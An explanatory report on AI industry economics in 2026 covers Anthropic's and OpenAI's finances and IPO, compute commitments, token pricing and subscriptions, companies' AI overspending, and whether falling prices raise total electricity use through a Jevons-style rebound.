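Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the quarterly figures from the version the company filed on November 2, 2026. The first-quarter column shows the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

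| Billion dollars, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Anthropic divides its revenue by the cost of compute, its largest expense, to track how well sales keep up with that expense. In the last quarter of 2025, it had less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it had $2.08, according to Tully. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the cost for the first half of the year, which implies a figure of about $1.40 for the first quarter. The ratio counts all compute, including what Anthropic uses for research.

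Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

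The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, and Anthropic hasn't published how much of it was a premium for buying short-term. An 11% discount would have erased the operating loss. The company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and had underestimated demand, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

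Anthropic's net losses, like OpenAI's, are mostly on paper. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, largely because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes had in effect already been converted. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

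### Does serving make money?

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that each of their models earns enough to pay for its own development, and that the companies lose money only because they are spending more on the next one. Zitron has argued for years that they lose money on the service itself. Obsolete quotes him as writing in September 2025 that the cost of the compute an average user needs "vastly exceeds" what that user brings in, and two months later that OpenAI was spending two or three times its revenue on inference alone.

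Growth affects the two kinds of loss differently. If a company spends $1.20 on serving for each dollar of sales, doubling its sales doubles the loss on serving. If it spends 60 cents, growth brings it closer to covering a fixed research bill.

The accounts Zitron obtained contradict his claim that inference costs twice revenue. Twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $26 billion, but the company spent less than $15 billion on everything except research. Obsolete concludes that the data prove OpenAI makes far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve. That is too strong, because nobody outside the company knows where the accounts record the cost of serving free users. A safer conclusion is that OpenAI at least broke even on serving and may have earned a good margin.

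The evidence for Anthropic is clearer. It spent $8.945 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that, under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Revenue was $16.3 billion. Serving has other costs, and Anthropic lists inference for free users separately, according to the report quoted at Obsolete, but neither would easily close the gap between revenue and the cost of serving customers.

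These are averages, and a provider can profit from its customers as a group while losing money on the heaviest users. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites an analysis of subscriptions by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. SemiAnalysis assumed that the provider's ordinary price per token was four times its cost, and still found that a subscriber who used a quarter of the permitted amount cost at least $1.25 to serve for every dollar paid. The blog considers the fourfold assumption implausible, and the loss is larger if tokens cost more than SemiAnalysis assumed. Agents make this problem worse because one subscriber can run several all day.

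Sevilla and colleagues tested the executives' argument on GPT-5. Because nobody publishes revenue for a single model, they added up OpenAI's revenue from all its products during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. The total was about $6 billion, and inference cost $4 billion. Their rounded estimate of the gross margin was 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. Subtracting the costs of staff, marketing and administration left almost nothing, and paying Microsoft its share of revenue probably turned the result into a loss.

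They then compared the gross profit of about $2 billion with the around $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the launch alone. GPT-5 therefore didn't pay for its development before OpenAI replaced it. The choice of four months is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and some of that research will benefit later models. But they assumed OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, and the audited figure is $19.18 billion, so the shortfall may be larger than they thought.

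The argument that AI providers lose money only on research is reassuring only if a provider could stop doing that research. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base version of GPT-5 within three months. A provider that stopped developing models would save billions at first, then lose customers to rivals that continued. For as long as competition works this way, research is a regular cost of staying in business, and a gross margin that leaves it out overstates how profitable the service is. A provider can still grow out of its losses if revenue rises faster than research spending, as it did at both companies in their latest published results.

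### Shareholders take the first losses

OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash, enough to cover roughly one more year of operating losses at the 2025 rate. It has since raised $122 billion in a round led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. The company expects to need more. In a July 2026 presentation to investors, it projected compute spending of $856 billion, up from about $600 billion in February, according to Stan's (2026) *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in between 2026 and 2030.

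Buyers of OpenAI's shares are therefore paying part of the cost of answering users now and most of the cost of research for future models. They accept this because they hope the company will become very profitable, but if it doesn't, they will have subsidized its users.

Anthropic has passed some of this risk to the public by selling shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a planned price of $70 to $78 a share. About 97% of the shares in that version of the offer were new, so most of the money would go to the company rather than to existing owners. The shares sold for $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, and trading began on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they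 closed that day at just over $97.

People who never chose to invest in AI may soon own some of these shares. Index funds buy shares across the whole market, so they could bring Anthropic into the 401(k) accounts that many Americans use to save for retirement (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

### Promises to buy compute

Anthropic has committed to pay about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades for leases and purchases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total includes some agreements signed after September 30, 2026. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is relying on much more sales growth.

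According to Deutscher, Google and Broadcom account for nearly a third of the total, and Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX account for more than $100 billion each. Tully examined seven contracts worth a combined $630 billion in the first version of the filing and found that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of this. It would owe that money whether or not it used the capacity.

Long contracts have advantages for Anthropic too. An investor interviewed by Fortune (2026) wanted to know how much of Anthropic's compute was owned or leased long-term, because that makes costs predictable, while short leases can become expensive when chips are scarce. Events in the third quarter supported this. Longer commitments lower Anthropic's cost per token if demand keeps growing, but increase its losses if it doesn't.

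Contracts differ in how they divide this risk. In an agreement disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus data centres, according to the investment firm Inter Capital. Inter Capital and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) both report that either company could leave with 90 days' notice. The full contract was worth up to $45 billion, but Anthropic was bound to pay for only about three months, or $3.75 billion. The clause left SpaceX at risk of losing its customer, and Anthropic at risk of having to move its work at short notice if SpaceX took the capacity back.

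Anthropic is also starting to buy chips and install them in buildings that other companies operate. Its purchase commitments were $55 billion at the end of 2025 and, according to Deutscher, had reached about $314 billion by the third quarter of 2026. If the chips it buys lose value quickly, Anthropic will bear the loss. Until now its suppliers have mostly carried that risk, and Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026.

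The company is better protected against a bad year than it was a few months ago. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Together with the money from the share sale, that would cover about a quarter of the commitments.

OpenAI's obligations are larger, at about $1.2 trillion according to PitchBook. Obsolete counts around $1.4 trillion in deals from late 2025. Totals like these can mix firm orders with plans that the parties may still change, so they are a poor measure of what OpenAI would owe if it stopped growing.

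### Cloud companies, chip suppliers and lenders

If an AI company ran out of money, it could not keep its promises to pay for compute, and its suppliers would be left with the buildings and chips they had bought to serve it. They could rent these to someone else, but probably at lower prices, since an AI company is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak.

The sums at risk are growing quickly. The IEA forecasts that the largest technology companies' capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, will exceed $700 billion in 2026, up from about $400 billion the year before. The companies record most of that as a cost later, through depreciation, so their current profits don't show its full effect. They can finance much of it from other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, which gives them protection against losses that a company selling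 only AI services lacks.

Several cloud companies also own shares in the AI companies they supply. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose money on its shares and lose a customer at the same time. Chip suppliers also invest in AI companies. Nvidia helped lead OpenAI's latest funding round, and OpenAI spends much of the money it raises on computing that depends on Nvidia's chips. When suppliers fund their own customers, demand can look stronger than it would be if AI companies had to pay for everything out of their revenue.

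Lenders can also bear losses when the equipment is bought with borrowed money. Cape Fear Advisors describes about $35 billion of debt secured on chips leased to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it, so if Anthropic stopped paying its lease, Broadcom would have to repay most of the debt. Lenders would depend on the resale value of the used chips for the remaining $6 billion. The guarantee presumably makes the loan cheaper, which lowers Anthropic's costs. Broadcom takes on risk that would otherwise fall on the lenders, and in return it sells more chips.

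## What users pay

The same question can cost a user nothing, part of a monthly fee or a couple of cents, depending on how the provider charges. In 2026, several providers moved business customers from flat fees to per-token pricing, which shifted more of the cost of agents onto the companies that use them.

### Free use, advertising and subscriptions

Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for a subscription, according to The Decoder. OpenAI keeps down the cost of serving the rest by giving them a small model. Since August 10, 2026, free users have had unlimited text chats, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the default model, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (2026). At the rates OpenAI charges large businesses, a 400-token answer to a 500-token prompt costs about 0.06 cents with Luna and 2 cents with the company's best model.

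Advertisers pay part of the cost. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ads below the answers for free users and for subscribers to Go, its $8-a-month plan, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). By early December, ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, so a full year may bring in much less. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so $3 billion would be about $3 per user. PitchBook estimates that serving a free user also costs about $3 a year.

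Some free users give companies their data in exchange for access. Google uses what developers send to the free version of its Gemini programming service to improve its products, but not what they send to the paid version.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI predicted that Go would grow 36-fold that year to 112 million subscribers, while its $20 Plus plan would shrink by 80% to 9 million, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go*. At US prices, the two plans' combined revenue would rise from about $925 million a month to $1.08 billion. OpenAI would be serving two and a half times as many subscribers for 16% more revenue, or less in practice, because Go costs about $5 in India. OpenAI is therefore relying on advertisers to pay for much of the cheaper plan. In August, the Chinese report still put the number of subscribers at about 50 million. Either that figure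 is old or the forecast was much too high.

Companies also build AI into software that people already buy. When they include its cost in the product's price, customers who never use the AI help pay for those who do. But some AI tools inside other software are charged by use. Under some of its business contracts, OpenAI charges by the token for its tools in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

### Prices per token

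The table gives standard list prices in dollars per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and its rates for large businesses, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and, for Google's model, Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026).

| Model | Date, 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
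| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | November | $0.75 | – | $3.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | October | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because generating a token occupies the chips for longer than processing one. The exact ratio seems to be more a convention than a measure of that difference, since it is five to one for every model in the table even though their prices differ 80-fold. Some older OpenAI models have ratios of six or eight to one.

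Cached input costs less because the provider reuses intermediate results from processing the same text earlier. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. The longer period presumably costs more because the results take up memory that other requests could use.

Reading stored text costs 10% of the input price on most of Anthropic's models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. Hausfather used the 10% ratio to estimate his agents' electricity use, but it is a weak basis for estimating energy because a company can change it from one model to the next.

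Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic halves its prices for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, and doubles them for a fast mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as quickly. These differences are consistent with the savings from batching, since a provider can hold requests that aren't urgent until it has a large batch or an idle machine. Very long prompts can also cost more per token. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts above 200,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate on recent models for prompts of up to a million tokens.

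Open-weight models have no single list price, because any company can host them and set its own. The busy server in the earlier example, which was realistic for a mid-sized open model, cost $1.33 per million tokens generated. A host could charge twice that and still be far below the $40 price of the leading private models, although a mid-sized model can't do all the same work.

### A short chat and a long agent task

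Suppose one user sends Fable 5.2 a 500-token prompt and gets a 400-token answer, while another gives it the 50-step agent task from the earlier example. In that task, the record grows to 100,000 tokens. The model writes half of them, and the rest are files and test results. Over the whole task, the model receives 2.5 million tokens, about 2.4 million of which it has received before.

| | Short chat | Agent task without caching | Agent task with caching |
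|---|---|---|---|
| New input at $8 per million | $0.004 | $20.00 | – |
| Input stored for reuse at $10 | – | – | $1.00 |
| Cached input at $0.20 | – | – | $0.48 |
| Output at $40 | $0.016 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $0.02 | $22.00 | $3.48 |

With caching, the agent task costs about 170 times as much as the chat, compared with 1,100 times without it. The same task with caching would cost $3.96 on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 99 cents on the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol if Sol needed no extra steps.

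In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session costs 53 cents with caching, but the example uses an older model and assumes that it reads only 50,000 tokens in total, which is very little for an agent. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a short answer that uses 0.3 watt-hours costs roughly a thousandth of the chat's list price.

### From flat fees to metered billing

A flat fee works for the provider as long as most subscribers use much less than their plan allows. Anthropic's earlier business plans cost $40 or $200 per person a month, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. They included what Anthropic described as enough use for "a typical workday", and companies could buy more at token prices. In Forrester's view, agents made this arrangement unworkable because automated scripts can use far more tokens than a person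 typing.

The current Enterprise seat includes no usage, so customers pay list prices for every token on top of the seat fee. Forrester dates the announcement to May 2026. Companies with older seat types move to the new one when they next renew.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change to its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 1, 2026. Until then, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub says it absorbed much of the rising cost. It kept the monthly prices, but the $10 plan now includes $10 worth of tokens. At Fable 5.2's list prices, that would pay for 500 of the short chats above or fewer than three of the agent tasks. Users who reached their limit could previously continue with a cheaper model. Now they have to buy more tokens or wait for the next month, so heavy users pay more.

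Individual subscribers to Claude still pay flat fees, subject to usage limits. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus that it has changed these limits and may do so again, and that some changes have led to accusations that its disclosures were misleading or inadequate.

### Who subsidises whom

GitHub's admission is the most direct evidence that providers have charged heavy users less than it cost to serve them. Anthropic's prospectus gives an idea of how much spending varies among users. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who didn't use its coding agent, Claude Code, spent less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of Claude Code users on Enterprise plans spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

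Selling $1,500 worth of tokens on an old $200 seat may have lost Anthropic only about $20. The company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that average rate, the $1,500 worth of tokens would have cost about $220 to supply. A colleague who used $75 worth of tokens on a $40 seat would have cost $11. On these figures, light users helped cover the cost of heavy ones, but most of the heavy users' discount was revenue that Anthropic gave up. This is an inference from averages, and the usage limits on the old seats may have stopped anyone from using $1,500 worth.

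Light users of consumer plans probably pay more than they would if they were charged by the token. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and asks ten short questions a day uses about $6 worth of tokens a month, even at the list price of OpenAI's best model.

Paying customers and investors also cover the cost of free use. Anthropic records the computing for free access under sales and marketing, which cost $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. That total also includes advertising, staff and fees to sales partners, so the computing for free users cost less. The company treats free access largely as a way to win customers, since a programmer who likes Claude may persuade an employer to buy it.

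It is unclear whether business customers subsidise consumers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 included $13.06 billion from usage-based billing and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, but the subscription figure includes business seats. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many individuals subscribe or what they cost to serve. A heavy subscriber on a flat plan probably pays less per token than a business billed by usage, but a light subscriber may pay more, and the balance between heavy and light subscribers is unknown.

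Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI use as "still partially subsidized" and predicts that prices will become more realistic. This was an analyst's opinion, published before Anthropic's accounts. The accounts suggest that Anthropic's paying customers, as a group, are not subsidized, unless the price is also supposed to cover research on future models.

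### Companies that overspent

Metered billing exposed companies to costs that many hadn't planned for. Uber used a leaderboard to encourage use of AI coding tools, then spent its 2026 budget for them in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Silicon Canals reports that Claude Code cost Uber $150 to $2,000 a month per engineer. Uber then limited spending to $1,500 a month per employee, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

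*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Axios, 2026) reports that Uber's AI spending has been stable since April, even though weekly agent requests have grown 9.4-fold since February. With the model held constant, the cost per thousand requests fell 34% from its April peak. That would allow only about 50% more requests for the same money, so the rest of the growth must have come before April or gone to cheaper models. Uber now sends simple tasks to cheaper models and shows engineers what each session is costing.

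Uber also keeps stored text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for longer than that. If 100,000 tokens of stored text expire, storing them again for five minutes costs $1 at Fable 5.2's prices, while reading them back would have cost 2 cents. Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, said the savings didn't come from restricting access (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). But the company did cap spending per employee and the length of sessions.

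Other reported amounts vary widely:

- Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*. Over 20 working days, the lower limit still allows $4,000.
- The companies that spend most heavily on AI pay about $7,500 per employee a month, according to research by the payments company Ramp that Landymore cites. One employee elsewhere spent more than $150,000 in a month.
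- An unnamed company supposedly ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in one month. The Dallas Express notes that this rests on one consultant's account and that no company has confirmed it. The sum would be about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which is a reason for doubt.

Surveys suggest that unexpectedly high AI costs are common, but they don't show how serious the problem is. More than half of businesses report significantly higher AI costs than they expected (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*). The software company Cloudera found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs (Kelly, 2026, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*), but that figure counts a small redesign the same as a cancelled project.

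### What keeps prices down

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to watch each other's prices closely. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, and the models they replaced both cost $10 and $50. A company that raised its price alone would give customers a reason to try the other.

Customers also care about the cost of a finished task. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, although its input and output token prices are only 20% lower. The rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached input.

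Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. AT&T has cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending work to cheaper models, according to Blake, and wants to raise the share handled by open models from 40% to 60–70%. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

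Switching is harder when a company has built its work around one product. PitchBook argues that customers have embedded Claude Code so deeply in their systems for testing and releasing software that they won't easily leave it, even for a better model. Yet Silicon Canals reports that Microsoft told engineers in the division responsible for Windows and Office to move from Claude Code to Copilot by June 30, 2026, after metered bills used up the annual budget early. Microsoft had an unusually easy alternative, since it owns Copilot.

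Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company now offers lower token prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. These commitments would make its income more secure but limit its ability to raise prices. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

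## Whether growing use cancels the savings

Total electricity use is the energy per request multiplied by the number of requests. Google cut the energy behind its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in a year, so electricity use for such prompts would have fallen unless people sent more than 33 times as many. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 20-fold between 2023 and June 2026, from 50 million to roughly a billion, according to Ostrovsky. If both changes had happened at one company, and each user had kept sending the same number of similar prompts, its electricity use would have fallen by about 40%.

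But some requests now go to agents, which can use far more electricity than chat prompts. A service that answers 1,000 chat prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each uses 240 watt-hours. If ten of those prompts go to agents instead, at the 150 watt-hours each that Hausfather estimated for his own work, the total rises to about 1,740 watt-hours, or about seven times as much for the same number of requests.

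### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Suppose a service uses 100 kilowatt-hours a day and new software halves the energy per answer. If people ask the same number of questions, the service saves 50 kilowatt-hours a day. If the lower cost leads them to ask 40% more, it uses 70 kilowatt-hours and saves only 30. The rebound is the other 20 kilowatt-hours, or 40% of the expected saving.

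If people asked more than twice as many questions, the rebound would exceed 100% and total use would rise. This is the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who made the argument about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024).

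Whether total use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest case, elasticity is the same at every price:

use = constant × price^(−elasticity)

total spending = price × use = constant × price^(1 − elasticity)

Spending therefore rises as the price falls only if elasticity is above one. The table shows the effect of a tenfold price cut:

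| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as high | Half as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as high | Twice as high |

A company with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of exactly one, because it buys twice as many tokens when the price halves.

Electricity use follows the last column only if energy per token falls in the same proportion as the price, which may not happen. In the earlier example of a rented server, electricity made up about 3% of the cost of a token. A chip that used half the power, but cost the same and ran at the same speed, would make tokens only about 1.5% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, token use would grow by about 2%, and nearly all of the electricity saving would remain. Batching and smaller models can cause a much larger rebound, because they save expensive chip time as well as electricity.

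Total electricity use can also rise when elasticity is below one. If competition helps push prices down to a tenth while energy per token falls only to a third, token use grows fivefold at an elasticity of 0.7. Customers then spend half as much, but electricity use rises by two-thirds.

### The price of the same capability

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching an older model's score on six standard sets of test questions, called benchmarks, fell. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls were in the final year of the data, which end in early 2025, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

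Later data show a similar trend. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many AI companies. The lowest price for a model in GPT-4's class fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year.

Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in prices. The computing performance that a dollar buys rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest must have come from other sources, such as smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and thinner profit margins.

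The price of equally useful work has probably fallen less than the price of an equal test score, because models can score the same without being equally useful. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than private ones with the same measured intelligence, yet accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Customers evidently pay for something the scores don't measure, such as reliability or a trusted supplier.

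Token prices have fallen less steeply when they are not adjusted for quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. Prices of the most advanced models show no steady decline, largely because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

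Prices can also go up. Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026, according to Willison.

### Why a bill can rise while prices fall

Customers have used much of the price decline to buy better models. The average price paid on OpenRouter barely changed during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens read and $2 to $4 per million written, before discounts for cached text. Over the same year, the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index that combines several benchmarks. Even so, 90% of tokens in December came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best model scored above 0.7.

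A new version of a model can cost more to use even when it generates fewer tokens. OpenRouter found that costs rose by 49 to 92% for customers who switched their main model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although the new model generated 19 to 34% fewer tokens in response to longer prompts.

Replacing a short chat with an agent task can raise a bill much further. Token prices would have to fall 170-fold for the agent task in the previous section to cost the same as a short chat.

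### Growth in use and capacity

Few companies disclose how many tokens they process. OpenRouter served more than 100 trillion in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, processed 79 billion tokens a day there in early August 2026. Sol belonged to a group of OpenAI models that together had about 4.6% of OpenRouter's tokens, so the total must have been at least 1.7 trillion a day. That is about six times the 2025 average, if the 2025 total was close to 100 trillion.

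OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and token counts are only a rough guide to energy use. About 5,000 people using agents as heavily as Hausfather would use as many tokens in a year as OpenRouter processed in 2025, but most of those tokens would be read from a cache and need little computation.

Use can grow even faster among people with early access to new tools. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured at public prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. A year at that rate would be about a 4,000-fold increase, so it can't last long.

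Outsiders can estimate the supply of chips from companies' financial reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total stock of AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

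In November, Epoch AI estimated that the amount of agent work the world's chips could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Chips have also become more efficient, but much more slowly than sales have grown. In the second quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100 chips, with a combined power rating of 91 megawatts. In the same quarter of 2024, it sold about 649,000 of the newer H100s and H200s, with a combined rating of about 450 megawatts. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips sold in the 2024 quarter had nine times the computing capacity of those sold in the 2022 quarter and needed five times the power.

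OpenAI's growth shows the same pattern. The company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. Without more efficient hardware, it would have needed about a third more power each year for the same growth in computing.

### Electricity use so far and in forecasts

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By mid-2026, Ostrovsky put AI computing's power use in the "tens of gigawatts". The two figures may not cover the same equipment, but Ostrovsky also writes that the power data centres need for AI has roughly doubled every year.

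Official forecasts assume much slower growth. The IEA's forecast for AI-focused data centres, 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, implies growth of about 25% a year. If their electricity use doubled every year from 2025 instead, it would pass that figure in 2027. Delays in connecting data centres to the grid, or shortages of chips or money, could slow the growth. Installed capacity can also grow faster than electricity use if many of the new machines are lightly loaded.

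The American forecasts roughly agree if AI data centres use about half of their capacity on average. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all American industry used in 2025. At half capacity, which the Berkeley team assumes for grid connections, they would consume about 440 terawatt-hours a year. The Berkeley team's central forecast for 2030 implies roughly 360 terawatt-hours for AI servers, or about 410 with cooling and other overhead. But if the 100 gigawatts ran at full power all year, AI alone would use 876 terawatt-hours, more than the team's highest forecast for all data centres.

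Use has therefore grown fast enough so far to more than cancel the savings per answer, and all of these forecasts project that this will continue. They don't show whether the savings caused the growth.

### Looking for a rebound

To measure a rebound, researchers would have to compare today's electricity use with what it would have been if AI had not become more efficient. AI use has also grown because models got better, companies launched new products and people learned what the tools could do, so some of the growth would have happened at the old prices.

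Demirer and colleagues got around part of this problem by studying identical products. Several companies host the same open-weight models on OpenRouter at different prices, so a host's price can change while the model's quality stays the same. Comparing tokens sold with prices across all models gave an elasticity of only 0.55, but that figure is misleading because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also accounts for each host's usual popularity and daily changes in demand for each model, was 1.11.

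Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely. The elasticity above would be just high enough to cause one if it held for the whole market, but the market-wide elasticity must be lower. When one host cuts its price, it gains customers from other hosts, and those customers add nothing to total use. Some of the response may also be automatic, since OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper hosts without users choosing them.

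This is good evidence about short-run competition between hosts but weaker evidence about the whole market. The margin of error around 1.11 runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, and Demirer and colleagues did not measure the market-wide figure directly. They also accept that a Jevons effect could appear over several years, because companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

OpenRouter's discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI launched three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on July 9. From July 27 to August 14, developers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices to 20 cents per million input tokens for Luna and $2 for Terra. Together, the discount and the list-price cuts made Terra 60% cheaper than at launch and Luna 90% cheaper, while Sol's price stayed the same.

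| | Price compared with launch | Daily tokens | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

The last two columns are calculated from the prices and token counts as if the full discount had applied from the first day. Allowing for Sol's growth lowers Terra's elasticity slightly, to about 1.8, and leaves Luna's at 1.1.

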